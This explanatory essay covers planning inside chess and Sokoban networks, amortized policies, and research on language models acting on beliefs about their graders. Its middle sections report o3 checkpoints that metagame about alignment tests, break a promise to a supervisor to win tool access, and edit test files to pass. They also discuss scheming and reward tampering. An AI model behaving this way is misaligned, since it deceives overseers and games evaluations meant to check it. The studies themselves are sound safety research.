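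Leela processes the board as 64 squares, each with its own activations at every layer. The researchers changed the board slightly, such as by removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from that run into a run on the original position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, doing this to the most important of the other squares reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

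They also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Cutting a single connection in this component, out of about 1.5 million of that type in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

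This is strong evidence that Leela uses future moves to choose the present one, at least in difficult positions that it gets right. The experiment followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines, though this varies greatly with the position.

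Sandmann and colleagues then found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, since future moves were readable in the network and affected its output, but the last layers shifted the choice toward safer moves. When the researchers steered the activations to counter this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

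In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value head gave a better evaluation to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela chose. Comparing the two requires running the network on both positions, which a single run of the policy network doesn't do. External search does, and given enough search the full engine found the right moves. So a network can contain a good estimate of the objective and still choose an action without using it.

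Some evidence suggests that Leela represents how well it is doing in its internal features as well as in its final output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computations of a newer version of Leela into simpler features. One feature was active mainly in positions with a predicted value above 0.8 (89.9% precision), and another in positions below −0.8 (83.1% precision). The paper also traced separate, largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves. The precision figures indicate what the two features track, but don't measure how much the choice of move depends on them.

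Language models plan too, on a smaller scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found features representing a word the model would write later. These activated other features that shaped the text leading up to that word. Larger models planned more, but the ability was piecemeal and did not come from one general mechanism.

### Planning in Sokoban

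Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied how one type of network plays it. This type passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before each move. The network learned from rewards and was not given a model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and they sometimes changed when the first version led to a dead end. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving,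 the routes became more accurate.

To test whether the network followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added activations that marked the short route as unused and pointed to the start of the long one. The player took the long route in 90.1% to 98.8% of levels, depending on the layer edited, compared with roughly 30% for random edits of similar size. The corresponding edits to a box's route worked in 56.2% to 80.6% of levels, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random edits.

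*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar network on harder levels. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, and its plan changed faster while it did.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain channels, called path channels, map the squares from which a box or the player will move in a given direction. Learned weights extend these paths one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network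 solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

### A plan without the reward

The edits in these Sokoban experiments change the route but not the destination. They show that the plan guides the player, but not whether the network also represents the reward that made the destination worth reaching. In training, the network earned 1 point for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking it off, earned 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. A network that consulted this rule would prefer a shorter route because it would lose fewer points.

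Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. When they started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares, it chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill in on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network seems to favor whichever path first makes a strong connection to the target. This is usually the shorter path because paths grow one square at a time, so the network appears to prefer short routes without storing any penalty for length. The test used a single level and an artificial starting state, but its result agrees with the researchers' finding that the path channels do not record a plan's length.

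The two Sokoban papers from this group differ on what to call such a system. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing values. The 2025 paper argues that the path activations work much like a value function and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. It has better evidence that paths compete inside the network, but they compete on how strongly they connect boxes to targets. So even if the network is a mesa-optimizer, its objective differs from the reward rule. The network also has an output that predicts future reward for use in training. The 2025 paper suggests that this output probably counts the active squares in the path channels, which would mean the prediction is computed from the plan.

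A devaluation test would show the difference. If an engineer moves a target on the screen, the network plans a route to the new place. If the engineer changes the reward rule so that boxes on targets lose points, the frozen network has no input that could convey the change, so it keeps planning routes to the targets. It can change its route, but its pursuit of targets is as fixed as a habit. "Put the boxes on the targets" therefore has a run-time role in this network, while the full reward rule, including the penalty for each step, has only a training-time role.

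Leela's value head predicts the result of the game, which is also what its training rewards. In most other settings, an experimenter who finds a plan still has to separate the target from the reward and see which one the plan follows. This is easier with a language model, because the experimenter can tell it that the reward has changed.

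## Models that act on beliefs about their own reward

The Sokoban network could not respond to a changed reward rule because nothing in its input could convey the change. A language model reads text, and its first stage of training, pretraining, includes machine-learning textbooks, software tests and stories about AI systems that pursue reward. It can therefore write "the grader probably checks the format" before any grader has scored its work.

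Reinforcement learning can then strengthen this kind of thought. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The training software treats each word of this reasoning as an action, so a high reward also makes any remarks about the grader more likely. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If a single weight controls whether the model thinks about the grader, the formula from the maze gives an average gradient of 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.009. This gradient is small, but it has the same sign on every task where guessing what the grader checks helps.

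A training objective can acquire a run-time role when the reward shapes the weights so that the model guesses what earns reward and uses those guesses to choose its answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a seemingly stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

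### Why high reward does not reveal the motive

Most tasks don't put the grader and the user in open conflict, and then a high score says little about why the model earned it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, analyze the problem in terms of selection. They call any computation in the network that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. Training selects a pattern by giving it more influence, and it tends to favor patterns whose actions bring that about. For a coding agent, the chain of causes might look like this:

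actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

A motive can aim at any point along the chain. Suppose that one of ten tests contains a mistake, so that correct code fails it. An agent that only wants to write correct code passes nine. Agents with three other kinds of motive pass all ten:

| Motive | Why the agent passes the faulty test | What it does in an honest test |
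|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Passing raises the reward. | Takes the reward |
| Scheming | Reward preserves its influence, which it needs for a long-term goal. | Probably behaves well, so that developers release it |
| A mixture of narrower motives | One of them is to pass whatever tests it finds. | Depends on the mixture |

The three agents act alike during ordinary training, so their rewards don't distinguish them. In an honest test, developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for harmful or useless behavior.

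Mallen and Shlegeris find other reasons to expect either a single general motive or many narrow ones. A general motive may take fewer weights to store, and it still works on an unfamiliar task. Narrow motives need less reasoning, and if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one motive for each kind might be enough. Training also stops well short of the highest possible reward. Many models probably finish it without ever trying some of the tricks that would have raised their reward, so they keep habits from pretraining. The order of events may matter too, since an agent caught at a trick early may never try a subtler version.

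Even reward-seeking is not a single motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an AI safety group, distinguishes an agent that pursues the reward for a whole episode from one that pursues only the return on its current action. The return at step t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with a factor γ that reduces distant ones:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Language-model training usually gives a single reward at the end of an episode. If the discount factor γ is 1, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two agents behave identically. The post also describes influence-seekers, which give up reward if that helps them stay in use. An honest test could expose a pure reward-seeker but not an influence-seeker. The test also works only if the AI believes the offer, and developers who train a model against its failures may just teach it to stop believing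 such offers.

Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive by the choices it predicts and make no claim about mechanism. They note that their definition can describe any behavior as a set of motives that each apply in one situation. The maze habit, for example, would count as a motive to turn left at that junction. So a model could fit their description of a reward-seeker even if reward had no run-time role. Showing that reward has such a role requires evidence about what the network uses when it acts.

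### Reasoning about graders during training

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for such evidence in models' chains of thought in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 study for OpenAI. In tabletop games, players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, such as which hidden tests will run on its code or whether a monitor can see its notes.

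The researchers studied part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. They gave the checkpoints alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples in which the model remarked on being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a scenario about falsifying logs the model metagamed more while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

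Incentives affected how much the model talked about evaluation. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment, and it talked about evaluation much more over the course of training. There was no such increase when a low score would block deployment.

The OpenAI study also compared the end of this stage with the released o3, which had gone through further training. The share of samples with metagaming changed in different directions:

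| Scenario | End of capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Incentive to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log scenario, misbehavior fell as well, from 95.2% to 0.7%. The results don't show whether the model learned to behave well for the intended reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. In the underperformance scenario, misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use, and manual review confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

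The model's statements about reward poorly predicted its behavior. In a survey about seeking power, it considered a growing range of things that the test might reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started. A model can also recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. Counting statements about reward therefore can't show that a belief about reward causes an action.

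### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A causal test has to change a model's belief about what is rewarded and check whether its behavior changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training, an evaluator in a test, or a monitor that watches a released model.

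The researchers first tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes little effort but gave unstable results. When they put the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favored the grader over two rival authorities by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added a one-line label calling the task a "subtle_bug", the model instead favored the rivals by 9 and 5 points. In some transcripts, the model wrote that the stated preference might be a trap.

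The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's weights through synthetic document finetuning. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, set in a world where OpenAI's graders reward a certain style of code. They then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents describe what graders and people prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because a model trained on such examples might simply copy them.

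Planting a single belief did not work. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style for that reason. In the same way, a model that hears what graders like may infer that users like it too. The final design avoids this by setting the grader against a rival. Let f be a feature of the output, such as double quotation marks in code, and let ¬f be its opposite, single ones. One copy of the model learns that the grader G rewards f while a rival authority D wants ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of outputs with feature f, then

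grader gap = R(G rewards f, D wants ¬f) − R(G rewards ¬f, D wants f)

If the documents only primed the model to use double quotation marks, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero. A model that gave G and D equal weight would also have a gap near zero, and one that gave D more weight would have a negative gap.

The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which they expected to matter least. They matched the two sets of documents in number, length and structure, with about 4,600 documents in each set. They also ran pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, to check whether a model had simply become more responsive to authorities in general.

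### Early and late checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They used three features of coding style that don't affect whether the code works, and trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap against each of the three other authorities grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, with an estimated probability above 99.9% in each case. Gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The trend was uneven, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank in a test that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas.

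The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In this task, an agent needs a restricted tool to finish its work, and a supervisor will grant access only if the agent promises never to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made the promise and broke it:

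| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause the 87% rate. The large change was in the other copy, which mostly kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest under both conditions, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and so make it more salient. A second task, about falsifying reports, also showed a small gap between the conditions at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

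Because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change, the researchers measured the coding results in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p. On that scale, the promise-breaking gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2, so the late checkpoint still has a much larger gap.

### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy clearly favored the authority it had learned to please. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favored the grader. That explanation is plausible, but the method still did not recover the known answer every time.

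A harder check used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately. Both had been rewarded for passing software tests and had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. On one coding feature, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that behavior.

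The late o3 checkpoint might also have a larger gap because it uses the documents better, and it did mention them more often in its reasoning. But all four checkpoints could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, and the gap still grew when the researchers compared answers with reasoning of similar length. It also grew among answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, although on ten of the tests at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples did so. These checks cover the coding results but not the promise-breaking ones. The researchers have not yet tested the grader's preference against that of an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, which would show whether coding tasks simply make a model think of graders.

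The prompt-based tests also remain a problem because they did not show the late checkpoint to be more reward-seeking, and under some conditions the early one had the larger gap. Højmark and colleagues trust the finetuning result because the late checkpoint metagames more, which makes its response to a stated preference harder to interpret, and because they expected reward-seeking to grow with training. The late checkpoint is also worse at following prompts in general. These are good reasons to doubt the prompt-based ranking, but the expectation that reward-seeking grows can't also count as independent support for the finetuning result.

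### A belief about reward is not the reward

In the promise-breaking test, no grader had to reward the agent, and the graders in the documents were fictional. The two late copies came from the same checkpoint and had the same history of real rewards, so those rewards can't explain why one copy broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. They may explain why the late checkpoint responded so strongly to what it had learned about the grader, while the planted belief explains the direction of its response.

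A belief about reward therefore causes the model's behavior at run time, and that belief may be false. If it is accurate, the training objective both shapes the model in training and guides it at run time. Otherwise, the model pursues an objective it was never trained on, and might sacrifice a user's interests for something no grader has ever rewarded.

The experiment does not meet the strict test for a run-time role, which changes a representation and leaves the weights alone, because finetuning changes the weights. Comparing two copies cancels any side effect they share, but one set of documents could still have an effect the other lacks. Anthropic has more direct evidence from its model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that researchers there steered the model's activations against its representation of the grader, which changed its behavior and lowered its training reward.

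The o3 results come from a single training run, using checkpoints that had received no safety training and mostly short programming tasks, so they don't show how often the released o3 acted on such beliefs. The gap also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake (a reward-seeker, in Mallen and Shlegeris's terms) from one that uses it to protect another goal (a schemer), because both could produce a large gap. A mixture of fixed habits alone explains the gap less well, because a habit of writing double quotation marks would not reverse when the model learned that the grader prefers single ones.

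### Turner's later reply

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that training a model with reward need not make it pursue reward. As language models became known for "reward hacking", their behavior seemed to count against this argument. Turner replied in 2025 that the phrase covers two things. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, for example by writing the expected answers to a set of tests into its code. Turner's argument was about reward optimization, and almost all the behavior people had observed was specification gaming.

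Turner cited as evidence *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude by gradual steps to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which counts against a general urge to tamper with reward, at least in that model. But an AI could also optimize for reward without tampering, by choosing each action because it expects the action to score well. Turner acknowledged that there was no experimental data on this behavior and that nobody knew how to test for it reliably. A model's written remark about getting high reward would not settle the matter, since it could be loose talk, imitation of stories about AI, a means to another goal, or a real desire for reward.

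Turner also withdrew one of the 2022 arguments, that reward-seeking would have to develop early in reinforcement learning, before a system had a concept of reward, because pretrained models already have one. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than before, partly for this reason and partly because models may learn from their training text that smart AIs seek reward, and then imitate them. The claim that reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues still stands. The 2026 experiment doesn't undermine it, since there would have been nothing to measure if RL-trained models sought reward by definition.

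Turner expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has set conditions under which this would prove wrong. A published result would have to show a system that

- chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied settings;
- does so because of standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward; and
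- tries to influence the reward signal itself.

A second prediction also requires evidence that the behavior does not come from stories about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by repeating the result in a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI.

The July 2026 result does not meet these conditions. The late checkpoint's 87% is above the threshold but measures a different choice, because breaking the promise both finished the task and earned the supposed reward. In the coding-style tests, either style completed the task. The request for an odd number comes closer, since answering 4 meant failing the task to get the reward, but it is a single transcript the researchers chose as an illustration. None of these tests depended on the model altering a reward signal. The result comes closest to meeting the second condition, since the documents contained no demonstrations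 and the sensitivity to graders grew during o3's own training.

But it does provide some of the evidence that Turner said was missing. A model that changes its quotation marks to suit a grader is acting on its belief about what will score well, not exploiting a flaw in a test or tampering with its reward. The models that had learned to edit test files also bear on Turner's distinction, because after training that rewarded specification gaming, they were far more sensitive to what they believed graders wanted. The two behaviors are different, but training that encourages one may also encourage a form of the other.

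Turner's definition also differs from that of Højmark and colleagues in what the model must contain. Højmark and colleagues call a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the reward. Under Turner's definition, a system can be a reward optimizer without representing reward, as long as it reliably makes the right choices. A network that had merely stored those choices would qualify, even though reward played no part in its computation when it acted.

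## Policies that store answers and no objective

Engineers often build networks to store good choices because working out each choice afresh takes too long. They call this amortized optimization. Training does most of the computation in advance, so each later answer requires little. In an example from Amos (2022), *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 optimization problems from an image model in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them equally well from scratch took 8 seconds.

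### Learning the answers to a problem

Each problem has a context x, such as the current angles of a robot's joints, and an objective f(y; x), which gives the cost of answering y in that context. The best answer, written y*(x), is the one with the lowest cost. An ordinary solver looks for it by evaluating f on one candidate after another. In amortized optimization, engineers instead train a network so that its output ŷ(x) approximates y*(x) for every context that is likely to occur. They can use either of two losses, each averaged over contexts:

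regression-based loss = average of (ŷ(x) − y*(x))²

objective-based loss = average of f(ŷ(x); x)

The regression-based loss requires right answers from a slower solver or a human expert, but training never needs to evaluate f. This loss treats two errors of the same size alike, even if one is far worse under f. The objective-based loss requires no right answers, but training has to evaluate f and usually its gradient, and it can settle on an answer that is better than nearby answers but not the best.

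Amos also distinguishes models by whether they have access to the objective f after training. A fully amortized model maps the context to an answer without it. A semi-amortized model typically starts from a learned guess and improves it with a few gradient steps on f.

### A network with one weight

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let the objective be

f(y; x) = (y − x)² + k y²

The first term keeps y close to x, and the second penalizes large answers, with k setting the size of the penalty. The derivative with respect to y is 2(y − x) + 2ky, which is zero at y = x/(1 + k). If k is 1, the best answer is always half of x.

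Suppose the network has a single weight w and outputs ŷ(x) = wx. The objective-based loss is the average of x² multiplied by [(w − 1)² + kw²]. The regression-based loss is the average of x² multiplied by (w − 1/(1 + k))². Both are lowest at w = 1/(1 + k), so with k = 1 either loss trains the weight to 0.5. For example, if the average of x² is 1, the step size is 0.1 and w starts at 0, the objective-based loss moves w to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.39, and after ten updates to 0.497.

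Suppose the engineers freeze the weight at 0.5 and k then rises to 3. For x = 8, a solver's answer moves from 4 to 2, where the new objective reaches its minimum of 48. The network still returns 4, where the new objective is 64. A semi-amortized model could start from the network's answer and take one gradient step of size 0.1 on the new objective. That step would move the answer to 2.4 and lower the objective to 48.64, and a second would move the answer to 2.08.

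The network can't adjust because its weight stores the answers and not f. Nobody could work out f from the weight either, because training on a different objective with the same best answers, (y − x/2)², would also end at 0.5.

### Policy networks as amortized optimizers

In reinforcement learning, the context is the current state s and the answer is an action a. The quantity to maximize is Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking that action and then following the policy. A controller could search for the best action at each step, but engineers usually train a policy network to output it directly.

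Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, work this out for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. In each state, the problem is to choose λ, the mean and spread of a distribution over actions, so as to maximize

J = average Q − α × (divergence from a reference policy)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A standard policy network g solves this problem by direct amortization, and Marino and colleagues propose an iterative alternative:

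direct: λ = g(s)

iterative: λ ← g(s, λ, ∇J), repeated several times

In the direct version, the gradient of J affects the weights during training but has no effect on the network's output afterward. The iterative network receives the gradient while it computes an action, so it can respond if Q changes. Marino and colleagues list as drawbacks of direct amortization that the network can't follow a new objective and that it produces only one action even where several very different ones are good. Its actions are also somewhat worse than the best available, a difference known as the amortization gap. In their tests, the gap had only a minor effect on performance, but it made exploration during training less effective.

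Consulting value estimates also has a drawback, because the estimates contain errors. A more powerful optimizer is better at finding actions whose values are overestimated, and training on those estimates inflates them further. Marino and colleagues had to penalize uncertain estimates more heavily to keep their iterative method stable.

Millidge and colleagues apply the same classification to reinforcement learning more widely and count policy-gradient methods as typically amortized. The one-weight maze network fits this description because its weight of 4.53 stores the answer "left" much as 0.5 stores "half of x".

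Policy-gradient training resembles the objective-based loss because it scores the network's own actions. Behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, is closer to the regression-based loss. Amos points out that behavioral cloning doesn't require anyone to know the expert's objective. That objective may still explain the network's behavior, but it affects the weights only through the expert's actions.

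### Q-networks

The maze network with stored values, which compares estimates of future reward when it acts, is a simple Q-network. In Q-learning, the network outputs an estimate Q(s, a) for each action. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the training software changes the weights w by this rule:

w ← w + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] ∇Q(s, a)

Again, α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The expression in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the best estimate from the next state onward. Millidge and colleagues derive a softened version of this rule that adds a term rewarding varied actions and becomes standard Q-learning as that term shrinks to zero.

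Suppose the network must step forward once to reach the maze's junction, where a left turn earns 1 and a right turn earns 0, and γ is 0.9. With repeated updates, the estimate for "left" at the junction approaches 1. The step forward earns nothing, but its estimate approaches 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 because the best action at the junction is worth 1.

At run time, the network takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward r does not appear in this calculation, so the reward function has no run-time role.

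Engineers can also use a network that stores estimates to train one that stores answers. As Amos explains, several algorithms for robot control learn a Q-network and train a policy network to output the action with the highest Q-value. The policy's training uses the objective-based loss, with −Q as the cost. Engineers can delete the Q-network after training because the policy doesn't need its estimates to act.

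### Chess without search

Chess is a hard test for amortization because strong programs have traditionally relied on searching through sequences of possible moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and used the search engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to reproduce Stockfish's estimates without search.

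The largest network had 270 million weights. It took a position and a candidate move and predicted the chance of winning. The program ran the network on every legal move and played the one with the highest prediction. It didn't look at later positions, but it did compare predicted results, much like a Q-network. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks by behavioral cloning to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, which is closer to storing answers.

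In tests with smaller networks, the move-value version solved 83.3% of puzzles and the cloned version solved 65.7%. The move-value network had more training data, because it learned from a score for every legal move, while the cloned network learned from only one best move per position. Further tests with equal amounts of data suggested that this accounted for much of the difference, so the result doesn't show that comparing values is inherently better.

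The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast (blitz) games against people on the chess site Lichess, but 2299 against other programs. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while programs play on, because ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. They described 2895 as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label for any network of this kind, because online blitz ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits.

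Memorized positions can't explain the network's strength. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. So the weights store a way of computing an estimate from a position that also works on new positions.

Two of the network's failures came from information missing from its inputs and training labels. Its input was only the current board, so it could not detect when a move would bring about the same position for a third time, which allows a draw. It also dithered in winning positions. The labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or five, so many moves tied for best and the network could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%. The dithering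 is consistent with a network that compares chances of winning, since its estimates do not distinguish a quick win from a slow one.

### Stored answers against stored estimates

Later networks play better without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-weight network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. It can play the top move of its policy head, which takes one run of the network, or run its value head on the position after each legal move and choose the best. Ruoss and colleagues had tested other networks in both ways. Each tournament fixed the 2024 network's rating at 2299, so the results are roughly comparable:

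| Network | Plays the policy's top move | Compares values after each move | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, 2024 test | 2292 | 2418 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, convolutional | 2096 | 2168 | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela, Chessformer | 2374 | 2466 | Monroe and colleagues |

In every case, comparing estimates beats playing the stored answer by 72 to 215 points. Monroe and colleagues estimate that it also takes about 20 times as much computation. Searching further ahead helps more. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero reached 2470 and the Leela network from the 2024 test reached 2858. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also notes that a one-move search with a value network still beat pure policies, and tries to close the gap by training the policy to look ahead.

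One reason for the gap may be that Leela's policy head learned by regression on targets from a search, and the moves that score well in a search aren't always best for a player that can't search. To address this, Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for game results. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points. Puzzle results are therefore a poor guide to how these networks play whole games, although most studies of their internal workings rely on puzzles.

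### When the rules of winning change

The quadratic example predicts that a policy that stores answers will keep giving the old ones when the objective changes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) came close to testing this in chess in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network with 270 million weights by behavioral cloning and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of a search-based chess engine. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces but keeps checkmate as the aim. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every pawn to win. The network still made legal moves about 96% of the time in Horde, but it finished last.

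Horde changes the positions as well as the objective, and the Chess960 result shows that unfamiliar positions alone can make the network play worse. The network also did better as Black, whose aim had changed, than as White, who still has to give checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues observed that as Black it treated capturing pieces as an advantage. Capturing pieces is good in ordinary chess too, so the network could make progress toward the new objective without representing it.

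Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its programmers wrote it to pursue checkmate. The researchers used Fairy-Stockfish, a version with built-in support for chess variants. An explicit objective therefore doesn't make a program responsive to every change in the rules, but programmers can rewrite the objective, whereas a cloned network would need new training.

### Degrees of amortization

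A network can store one part of an objective and take another part as input. In the quadratic example, engineers could supply k as a second input and train a larger network on many values of k. The network could then learn to output x/(1 + k). With its weights frozen, it would return 2 for x = 8 and k = 3, as a solver would. If the engineers then replaced the squares with absolute values, making the objective |y − x| + k|y|, the best answer would be 0, but the network would still return 2. The size of the penalty has a run-time role in this network, while the squared form of the objective has only a training-time role.

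The same division can occur between a distant objective and a nearer one. The Sokoban network uses its targets at run time, but it serves the reward rule behind them only through behavior learned in training. Whether such a network is amortized depends on which objective is meant.

Amos's definition concerns the access to f that engineers give a model, but a network without that access might still learn to compute something like f internally. For deciding whether stored answers amount to goals, it is more useful to define a fully amortized policy more strictly, as one that neither represents nor evaluates the objective when it acts. The one-weight network meets this definition because it performs only one multiplication. A large network may not, even if it produces each answer in a single pass.

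Ruoss and colleagues raise the possibility of hidden search in their own networks, since a transformer might learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. When they kept the number of weights roughly constant, a 16-layer network solved 81.3% of puzzles and a 2-layer network solved 54.7%. This fits hidden search, but extra layers could help for other reasons, and a 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one.

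The evidence from inside Leela is stronger. Its policy network uses future moves in choosing the present one, as earlier experiments found, but it doesn't do so reliably. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can give checkmate at once with a queen capture, a move that a program would find by trying every move and checking for mate. The network gave the queen capture a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Some of its features tracked a bishop's support for the queen and a rook's defense, so it was computing tactical relations between pieces. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability of the checkmate to other features that gave too much weight to a defensive pawn.

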